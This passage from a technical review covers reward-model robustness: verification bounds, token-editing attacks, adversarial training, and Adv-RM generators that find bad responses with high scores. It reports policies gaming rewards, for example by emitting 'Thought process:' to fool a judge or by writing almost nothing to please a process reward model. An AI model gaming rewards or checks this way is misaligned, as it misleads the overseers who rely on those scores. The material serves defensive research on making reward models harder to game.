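With x₂ fixed at 0 in the example, the network outputs 0 at x₁ = −1 and 2 at x₁ = 1. The formula gives an upper limit of 1 + 2 = 3 between these points, which the network could reach only at x₁ = 0.5. Its output there is 1. Applying the formula on each side of x₁ = 0.5 gives limits of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 on the left and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on the right. The network reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, so three evaluations are enough to show that the maximum along this line is 2.

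With several inputs, the method nests one search inside another. For every trial value of the first input, it runs a complete search over the second, and so on. The running time therefore depends on how many inputs vary and much less on the size of the network. Ruan and colleagues analysed networks with up to 19 layers, but they let only 8 pixels vary in images of 14 × 14 pixels. In one image of a zero, the score for "0" started at 11.8 and could range from 7.0 to 13.4. A reward model may represent each token by thousands of numbers, which makes a nested search over even one token infeasible.

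The result is a proof only if K is large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues estimate K from the steepest slope observed so far, multiplied by a safety factor. If the network is steeper than this estimate somewhere between the evaluated points, a finite run can return an upper limit that is too low.

### A ceiling from the last layer

Some reward models have an upper limit that follows directly from their last two steps. Many language models normalise the hidden state with RMSNorm, which Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, write as

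h = γ ⊙ (x / ‖x‖) · √d

Here x is the vector before normalisation, d is its width (the number of entries), γ is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector x/‖x‖ has length 1, so h has length at most √d times the largest gain in absolute value. If the reward head reads h directly and computes r = w · h + b, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|r − b| ≤ ‖w‖ · √d · max|γᵢ|

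This ceiling holds for every prompt and response, whatever the earlier layers compute. A similar bound applies to LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) shows that each entry of LayerNorm's output stays within |γᵢ|√(d − 1) of the offset, regardless of the network's depth or the size of a perturbation.

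Suppose a model has width 4,096, a weight vector of length 1 and a largest gain of 2. Every score then lies within 1 × √4,096 × 2 = 128 points of b. Using the individual gains instead of the largest one gives a tighter limit, √d · ‖γ ⊙ w‖. If ‖γ ⊙ w‖ is 1.2, this limit is about 77. One normalised vector reaches it exactly, but there may be no text that produces that vector.

The ceiling is valid but gives little information about which responses deserve high scores. A response with a 3-point lead already has a predicted 95 percent chance of being preferred, while a ceiling of 128 allows a lead of 256. The ceiling also doesn't depend on the prompt, the response or the earlier layers, so it would stay the same if every earlier layer were replaced with random weights.

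A smaller weight vector lowers the ceiling without making the model more reliable. Dividing w by ten reduces the ceiling to 12.8 but also shrinks every difference between scores tenfold. If the KL coefficient β shrinks by the same factor, the optimal policy does not change. A cap that compresses only high scores does change the policy's incentives. Attacks such as TOMPA, which trains a generator to find bad responses with high scores, complement the ceiling by showing scores that the model actually reaches.

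### Verifying transformers

A tighter limit must account for the earlier layers. Most language models are transformers, whose layers combine attention with feed-forward networks. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of other tokens to get attention scores, which the softmax function converts into positive weights that sum to 1. The head outputs the average of the values under those weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, a 2026 paper, attributes the difficulty of verifying attention to the products between tokens and to the softmax.

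*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the main difficulty to the products in attention. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time, even when the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids. If the query also varies, the problem over boxes is NP-hard with only two tokens, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem is easier when tokens can only be substituted from a finite list, and Ataei shows how to solve that case exactly for a single head. This is encouraging for text, where an attacker chooses from a finite vocabulary, but a full model passes each head's output through many further layers.

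Earlier transformer verifiers also don't guarantee how close their limits are to the true worst case, so a high limit may mean that the model is fragile or only that the method is imprecise. The error in Ataei's certificate shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, so halving a small perturbation cuts the possible error to about a quarter. In tests on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the certificate was always tighter than CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

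Zhang and colleagues certify properties inside several layers of pretrained transformers, such as which token a head attends to most. They test BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. The certificates cover changes of only 0.001 to 0.002 in each entry of the token vectors. This is 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the certificates do not cover even a single word substitution.

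On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. Many of the uncertified cases may be stable, since an extensive search found no counterexample in 90.9 percent of cases. Some of the guarantees are weaker than a strict proof because, for deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate an error term from samples and enlarge it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks. They also provide a fully analytical bound as a fallback, but it is much looser.

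Most guarantees for large language models do not bound the network's worst-case output. *Vertex-Softmax*, a 2026 paper on exact bounds for softmax, lists filters around a model, statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, test suites and monitors that check a model's actions. A filter can provably catch certain prompts without limiting the score a reward model would give them. None of the verifiers described here has produced a tight upper limit on the score a multi-billion-parameter reward model can give arbitrary text.

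### Why attention resists a global bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Their simplest case represents each token by a single number. If one token has the value 0, all its attention scores are 0 and it attends equally to every token. The slope of its output with respect to its own value is then

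a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

where a comes from the model's weights, N is the number of tokens and Var is the variance of their values. With a = 1 and tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the slope is about 67. Moving the last two tokens to 100 and −100 raises it to about 6,667. The more the other tokens differ, the more a slight change in the first shifts its attention from one to another. No single K covers every case.

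The theorem does not rule out a bound for a real language model. The model's token vectors are bounded because they come from a finite vocabulary. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes this and relies on such bounds. Normalisation also bounds the inputs to attention in deeper layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, accordingly describes self-attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

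For bounded inputs, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows no faster than √n, up to a constant factor, where n is the sequence length. In BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of roughly n^(1/4) on ordinary text, but they also constructed inputs to the attention layer for which the constant grew like √n. Making a sequence 100 times longer multiplies n^(1/4) by about 3 and √n by 10. Measurements on ordinary text can therefore understate how sensitive a model is to inputs chosen by an attacker.

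The standard method for combining layers multiplies their Lipschitz constants, which can make the bound much looser. The result is exact in the two-input example, where both layers have a constant of √2 and the product is 2. But 24 layers with a constant of 3 give a product of about 280 billion, even if no change in the input is stretched by a factor of 3 at every layer.

### Networks built to have a small constant

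Developers can instead limit the Lipschitz constant during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting the size of the weight matrices and modifying attention and the connections between layers. A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare text with 60 percent accuracy.

Constraining the bound reduced accuracy more on internet text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2 percent accuracy, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10^264, which is useless as a guarantee. In practice, the model's activations were much smaller than this bound suggests. The largest on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that activations stay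 small on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that they would on text selected by an optimiser.

Image models have scaled further. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The networks avoid attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control. They use orthogonal matrices, which preserve vector length, and shift features between neighbouring image positions. Every component has a constant of at most 1, so the product across layers is also at most 1.

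Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two perturbation sizes on ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0 percent of clean images correctly and certified 41.2 percent as correct under every permitted perturbation. For a radius of 1, these figures fell to 41.0 and 22.4 percent. Doubling the model from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by only 1.3 percentage points.

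LipNeXt shows that a network with billions of parameters can have a useful deterministic certificate, but Hu and colleagues tested it only on image classification. If a reward model had a Lipschitz constant of 1, its score could change by no more than the total Euclidean distance its token vectors moved. This would limit the effect of a small change, but a complete rewrite could move the vectors much further. If a rewrite moved each of 400 token vectors by a distance of 1, the total distance would be √400 = 20, and the certificate would still allow the score to rise by 20 points.

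## Small edits that raise a score, and training against them

No verifier can yet bound how much an edit could raise a large reward model's score, so researchers measure this weakness by attacking the models. Tamber and colleagues attacked the same reward models in several ways, all by editing existing responses, and then trained the models to resist these attacks.

### How an existing response gains score

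The simplest attack makes crude character and word edits, such as scrambling letters, repeating a word or moving it. It needs only the reward model's scores.

HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, replaces whole tokens. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to one token's vector, or embedding, e₁. Swapping in a token with embedding e₂ changes the score by roughly

g · (e₂ − e₁)

The attack uses this estimate to shortlist replacements, then checks their actual scores. It requires access to the model's parameters, and the resulting text rarely makes sense.

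Another attack uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. The attack hides a word, collects alternatives that fit the context, and keeps the ones that score best. The text stays fairly readable, and the attacker again needs only the reward model's scores.

In sentence insertion, a language model adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement for a health product, somewhere in a good response without changing the original wording.

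The three editing attacks use beam search, which at each step keeps the 16 best versions found so far and tries 16 variants of each. With a limit of 512 steps, one attack can score about 131,000 texts. Each edit is small, but together they can change the text a lot. In one illustration, a response that complied with a harmful request overtook a polite refusal in score after 371 gradient-guided swaps, or after 195 masked-model swaps, all in the last part of the text.

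### What counts as success

The test prompts come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs one chosen response with three rejected ones. Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt on which any of the tested models already preferred a rejected response. They sampled 100 of the remaining prompts and attacked all three rejected responses to each, which gives 300 attacks per model. An attack succeeds if the rejected response then outscores the chosen one, so every success reverses a judgement the model originally got right.

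An attack that inserts a sentence into the chosen response succeeds if the sentence raises that response's score. The response does not have to outscore another one, as it does in editing attacks, and there is no long search for the best sentence, so success rates for insertion and editing are not comparable.

Nobody re-rated the edited responses. This matters little for crude edits, which almost certainly make a response worse, so any gain in score is an error. Masked-model swaps are harder to interpret because they can change the meaning. In the illustration above, the swaps added advice to make sure the product could not cause harm and a remark that such content is illegal, so a higher score may be partly deserved. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a separate test of single edits, where many masked-model swaps fit the context and a small rise in score may mean little.

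### Training against the attacks

Tamber and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one of Meta's open language models, with a linear head for the score. During training, they added a hinge penalty for edits that raise the score. If y is a response and y′ an edited version, the penalty is

w · max{0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y)}

where w sets the strength of the training. Suppose the original scores 1.2 and w is 0.5. An edited version that scores 1.9 adds a penalty of 0.35, while one that scores 0.9 adds nothing. The penalty therefore leaves the model free to mark down a garbled response. A penalty on every change in score would teach it to ignore the damage.

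Embedding perturbation uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the token embeddings during training, within a limit ε, and trains the model to be robust to these changes. The perturbed vectors usually don't match any real token, but the method avoids a slow search through possible words.

The combined method uses crude edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and embedding perturbation. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. Each cell shows the attack success rate and, for the editing attacks, the average number of steps to success in brackets.

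| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
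| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training reduced the number of successful attacks out of 300 from 280 to 188 for crude edits and from 286 to 194 for gradient-guided swaps. It gave little resistance to masked-model swaps, which still succeeded 291 times, compared with 298 before. None of the training methods used masked-model swaps, so this column measures resistance to an unfamiliar attack.

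Embedding perturbation helped least of the four methods in the combination, probably in part because its perturbations are tiny (ε of about 0.0001) and seldom come near another token's embedding. Raising ε fourfold helped only slightly, and attacks that inserted sentences then succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, more often than with no adversarial training.

Training against gradient-guided swaps alone, at the highest strength, produced a more robust model than the combination at medium strength. It reduced attack success to 30.3 percent for crude edits, 42.0 percent for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7 percent for masked-model swaps. It did less against inserted sentences, which still succeeded 1.04 percent of the time.

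These gains came with only a small drop in accuracy. The combined model averaged 62.9 percent on two benchmarks of human preferences, compared with 63.3 percent for the model without adversarial training. Loss on held-out pairs fell slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177.

More preference data can also improve robustness, though not reliably. The Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, without adversarial training as far as Tamber and colleagues know. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, crude edits succeeded 57.3 percent of the time and masked-model swaps 89.7 percent, both lower than for the combined model. However, the 8-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than the 3-billion one to all four attacks, with crude edits succeeding 84.0 percent of the time.

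### Why the number of steps matters

Almost every attack succeeds with enough search, and success rates near 100 percent make it hard to see differences between models. Combined training lowered the success rate of masked-model swaps by only 2.3 percentage points, but it raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. For crude edits and gradient-guided swaps, the average number of steps nearly tripled.

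A small search budget makes a defence look better than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine. With a limit of 128 steps and a narrower beam, training against crude edits seemed to cut the edits' success rate from 72.2 to 9.3 percent. With 512 steps and a wider beam, the success rate was 99.7 percent without the training and 78.0 percent with it, so most of the apparent protection came from stopping the search early.

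Even a failed 512-step attack doesn't prove that a response is safe. Proving that would require a robustness certificate for text edits. The number of steps is best treated as a rough measure of how much search a successful attack needs. Needing more steps could matter in policy training, where the search is also limited, but nobody has established how many editing steps correspond to one policy update.

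### What happened when policies trained on these models

Tamber and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, computing advantages from groups of four responses per prompt. They compared a reward model without adversarial training (the base model) with combined models at medium and high strength, using KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02.

Policies trained on the combined models tended to stay closer to their starting point. KL divergence per token was highest with the base reward model and lowest with the high-strength combined model. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of responses to about 1,770 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. At a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy trained on the medium-strength combined model won 46.1 percent of comparisons and lost 39.9 percent, with the rest tied.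 Its average advantage was 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. At 0.01, it won 46.3 percent and lost 42.6 percent, with an average advantage of 0.07. Both differences are statistically significant, as are similar ones for the high-strength model.

Tamber and colleagues interpret these results as a reduction in reward hacking. But the judge found that even the policy trained with the base reward model improved overall, which does not fit the usual definition of reward hacking. At a KL coefficient of 0.02, that policy beat the original language model in 52.5 percent of comparisons and lost 40.3 percent. With the weaker penalty of 0.01, its wins rose to 55.5 percent, whereas overoptimization would have lowered quality. The policy may still have exploited some of the reward model's errors, but not enough to outweigh the improvement.

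The lower KL divergence also has more than one possible explanation. The policy may move less because the reward model has fewer errors to exploit, or because the reward model barely distinguishes between responses. Tamber and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to a common mean and spread, measured on the original policy's responses, so a simple difference in units can't explain the result. But the combined models could still give weaker rewards for unfamiliar text, including good text.

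Accuracy could explain part of the preference gain, because the 8-billion-parameter combined model at medium strength was also more accurate than the base model, at 67.8 against 66.9 percent. It is less likely to explain the whole gain, because the high-strength model's policies did as well as the medium-strength model's, even though its accuracy was 67.1 percent and its loss was slightly worse than the base model's. Robustness therefore probably helped, but the benefit was small and was measured with only one judge. A more direct test would track a gold reward throughout training to see whether it starts to decline later, or falls less, with the robust model.

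### When resistance to edits fails to carry over

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested both an editing attack and policy training against process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The editing attack added tokens chosen by gradient search to flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, it raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.237 to 0.954, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.287 to a peak of 0.352, with 50 tokens. The attack failed on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, whose average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

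Policy training nevertheless exploited the Qwen model. Policies in these experiments reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. The Qwen model scores a solution by its weakest step, and the policy learned to avoid errors by writing very little and leaving out the mathematics. The editing attack could not have found this strategy because it only added tokens and left the flawed solution in place. A test that makes the attacker start from an existing response can therefore miss the reward model errors that a policy finds most easily.

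Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness after a training run collapsed. The reward came from a language model that compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. In later tests, this judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, accepted "Thought process:" as a complete answer to 67 percent of the questions in one dataset.

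Training on similar text largely removed the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled those sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. On a dataset of open questions, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a blank response 11.5 percent of the time when trained without these additions and 0.1 percent of the time when trained with them. The improvement extended to punctuation marks and openings that weren't in the training data. These judges give a verdict instead of a continuous score, so the result may not transfer to scalar reward models, but it shows that training examples can fix a known, narrow weakness.

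### Changes that should not affect the ranking

Reward models also fail on changes that nobody selected to fool them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Most of the changes preserve meaning. Some add quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, some paraphrase or introduce typing errors, and others are specific to code, mathematics or safety. The changes usually apply to both responses, so even one that makes the writing worse should not change the ranking.

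In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so it had evidently been using the format as a clue.

All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy, including three generative ones, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The scalar model with the best original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes. High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't imply a stable ranking. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reward models that evaluate a robot's behaviour from images. Such a model can be accurate on average and still give a different result when someone rewords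 the instruction.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Their model learned from human ratings, so its loss is a regression loss with an extra term:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of y written by a language model, and α is 10. If the rating is 3.0 and the model scores the response 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7, the rating term is 0.04 and the paraphrase term is 2.5. The loss therefore penalizes inconsistency much more than a modest error in the score. Unlike the hinge penalty, the paraphrase term penalizes both increases and decreases in score, because a faithful paraphrase should score the same as the original.

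The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the original benchmark and after the changes.

| Subset of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky conversations, paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in accuracy when questions were changed, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original questions, while accuracy on the changed questions rose by 3.6 points. On safety questions, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the changed versions. The clearest gains were in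 ordinary chat and reasoning, where accuracy on changed inputs rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points.

The benefit extended to changes other than paraphrasing. On reasoning questions, for example, the loss from all other changes fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same rating also helped, but less than penalising the difference.

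To test the effect on a policy's output, Wu and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-64 selection. They also fine-tuned a language model on responses selected this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the results and preferred the output from the paraphrase-trained reward model to that from the standard one in up to 59 percent of cases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases, so the reward model trained on them may have picked up some of the judge's preferences. Wu and colleagues also checked that differences in length did not account for the result.

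### Why paraphrase training did so little against attacks

Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training left attack success rates almost unchanged. Crude edits succeeded in 278 of 300 attacks, down from 280, and gradient-guided swaps in 282, down from 286. Successful attacks took somewhat longer, with the average for crude edits rising from 98 to 128 steps, but results at other training strengths showed no consistent trend. They therefore left paraphrases out of the combined method.

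In reWordBench, each change is fixed in advance and most apply equally to both responses, so a model passes if the two scores move together. An editing attack instead changes only the rejected response, tries thousands of variants and keeps the one whose score rises most. A model whose scores vary slightly at random could pass reWordBench, but the attack would find the edits that raise the score. Wu and colleagues expect that changes designed for a particular model would cause larger losses than the fixed changes in their benchmark.

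Paraphrases are also fluent, whereas crude edits and gradient-guided swaps soon produce text that no paraphraser would write. Masked-model swaps come closer to ordinary language, but they often change the meaning, so training on texts with the same meaning does little to make a reward model robust to them.

Training strength may also matter. Tamber and colleagues gave the paraphrase loss a weight between 1/2048 and 1/512, compared with 1/2 for crude edits at medium strength, while Wu and colleagues used 10. These figures are only loosely comparable because a weight's effect depends on the size of the loss it multiplies. A heavier paraphrase penalty might still have improved resistance to attacks, but neither study tested that.

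*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support for using paraphrases to protect against fixed changes. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to make a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to notice the difference. Adding pairs that should tie, including paraphrases, made the reward model more robust than training on the quality changes alone. But other kinds of tied pairs worked better, and the paper notes that a paraphrase can accidentally alter what made the response good.

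### Training with responses to other prompts

A reward model can learn a shortcut without anyone attacking it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer response wins in 80 percent of training pairs, a model can be right 80 percent of the time just by counting tokens. In their data, the chosen response was longer in about 60 percent of pairs. They call such features artifacts and try to remove them without listing them first.

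The method creates extra training pairs using responses from other prompts. Suppose the training data contain a cooking question with a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, and legal questions with answers C and D. For the cooking question, the method adds pairs that rank both A and B above C, because only A and B are on topic. It labels C and D as a tie. A long, neatly formatted legal answer now loses to a short cooking answer, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner. These labels are correct only if even a rejected answer is better than one on the wrong subject.

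This produces 14 extra pairs for each original one, and most of them are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the extra pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. The gain came mainly from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent.

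Liu and colleagues also tested how the reward model affects a policy. In best-of-64 selection, the responses chosen by the robust model averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for those the ordinary model chose. The robust model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 62.8 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the ordinary model. The unadjusted win rate rose much less, from 57.6 to 63.0 percent, so much of the measured benefit comes from achieving similar or better quality with shorter responses.

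They then trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the better response in each of a fixed set of pairs. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5 percent when the ordinary reward model labelled the pairs and 52.5 percent when the robust one did. Removing the ties from the robust model's training data lowered the win rate only to 51.7 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from the pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.

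In the study's closest equivalent to an attack, Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it at random to newly generated responses and counted how often each reward model selected one that contained it. The model with augmented training did so less often. The method can therefore weaken a shortcut that a model would otherwise learn from the training data, but the researchers chose the phrase in advance and did not search for others.

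The policy tests have a similar gap. For DPO, the reward models labelled the original policy's responses once, before training. The policy never generated new responses for scoring, so it could not adapt to the reward model's errors. Best-of-64 selection does search for high scores, but only among responses that the original policy would write anyway. The robust model is also a pairwise model, which takes two responses together and predicts the better one without scoring each separately, so these results are indirect evidence about scalar regressors.

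Srivastava and colleagues later tested the same augmentation on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, again with pairwise models. Average accuracy after the changes was 60.0 percent for an ordinary reward model, 64.7 percent with augmentation from other prompts and 67.9 percent with Crome. The augmentation gives some protection against changes it was not designed for, but all three models were far less accurate than on the original benchmark, where they scored 81 to 85 percent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains generators to find bad responses with high scores, also describes the augmentation as effective.

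## Generators trained to find bad responses with high scores

A language model trained as an attacker simulates reward hacking more closely than an editing attack does, because it writes whole responses instead of changing existing ones. Like a policy in training, it learns from the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning.

Maximising the score is not enough to expose errors, because many high-scoring responses are good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then tested it on new prompts. Only 7.6 percent of its responses counted as successful attacks. The policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as excessive formatting. An attacker therefore needs a way to tell overrated responses from good ones while it searches.

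### Disagreement as a search signal

The paper's method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to help find bad responses that the target model scores highly. Reward models with different training tend to agree on text similar to their training data and disagree on text unlike it. If the target model rates a response highly and the second model rates it very low, the response is probably unusual and probably bad.

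Let r₁ be the target model's score and r₂ the second model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T be the average r₁ of the original policy's responses to the same prompt. The attacker's reward for a response is

r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − C otherwise

The constant C ensures that a response scoring below T always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. Above T, the attacker gains mainly by lowering r₂, because λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 2 with both gets −18.

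Without this heavy weight on r₂, the attacker could produce responses that both models score highly, with one score slightly above the other. After training, a filter keeps only responses that score above T and for which the disagreement between the models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the original policy's responses.

The researchers first tested Adv-RM in a setting with a known gold reward, the large reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They used it to label a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels, with the data in different orders. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target model scores the response above the original policy's average and the gold reward scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average. Adv-RM met this criterion on all 128 test prompts, with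 four attempts at each. The overtrained policy met it on 1.3 percent of them, and TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, met it on none.

Each part of the method contributed to its success. On the training prompts, the full method succeeded 92.9 percent of the time. The rate fell to 73.3 percent without the filter, to 16.4 percent with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold T.

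Disagreement is a good sign of low quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 among the original policy's responses and −0.70 among the attacker's. Penalising disagreement throughout policy training may therefore mostly add noise, even though it works well for finding attacks.

### How the researchers confirmed low quality

The next targets were three released reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and two NVIDIA Nemotron models, with 70 and 340 billion parameters. No gold reward exists for these models, so judges took its place. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

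Four human annotators compared 50 samples per method without knowing which attack had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged 128 prompts. Their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was reversed. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
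| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B | Overtrained policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron 70B | Overtrained policy | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Nemotron 340B | Overtrained policy | 18 | 23 | 19 |

Adv-RM beat the other attacks under every judge, but its success rate on Nemotron 70B ranges from 24 to 83 percent depending on the judge. The researchers suggest that language-model judges can be fooled by the same responses as the reward model. A preference also counts only if it holds in both orders, so inconsistent judging lowers the count. The human figures deserve the most weight, but with 50 samples their standard errors on the two Nemotron models are 5 to 6 points, too large to distinguish 79 from 83 percent.

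The attacker found a different weakness in each model. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B still gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated responses without punctuation. No one had to guess these weaknesses in advance.

### Transfer between reward models

An attack transfers if a response designed to fool one reward model also fools another. Adv-RM found weak transfer for Skywork 27B and none between the two Nemotron models.

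Part of this result follows from the method. When the target was Skywork 27B or Nemotron 340B, the second model was Nemotron 70B. The attacker was rewarded for finding text that Nemotron 70B scored very low, so those attacks could hardly have fooled Nemotron 70B as well. The attacks on Nemotron 70B are better evidence against transfer. Their second model was an in-house one, so the search did not rule out transfer to Nemotron 340B, but none occurred.

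Many models do give too high a score to responses that exploit more common biases. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the same pairs of a good response and a hacked one. Depending on the model, the good response scored higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average. In the hedge stripping category, it scored higher only 21 percent of the time with one model and 40 percent with another. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

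Reward models thus seem to share some errors but not others. Adv-RM searches for errors that its two models don't share, since the attacker gets no reward for a response that both overrate. The researchers acknowledge that the method misses shared errors. This limitation matters for policy training, which reinforces an overrated response whether or not other models would overrate it too.

### Retraining on Adv-RM's finds

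To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They chose ordinary responses with above-average scores so that the preferred response would be reasonably good. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so the method relies on the adversarial responses being bad nearly every time.

They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. The researchers suspect the adversarial responses are too similar, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits.

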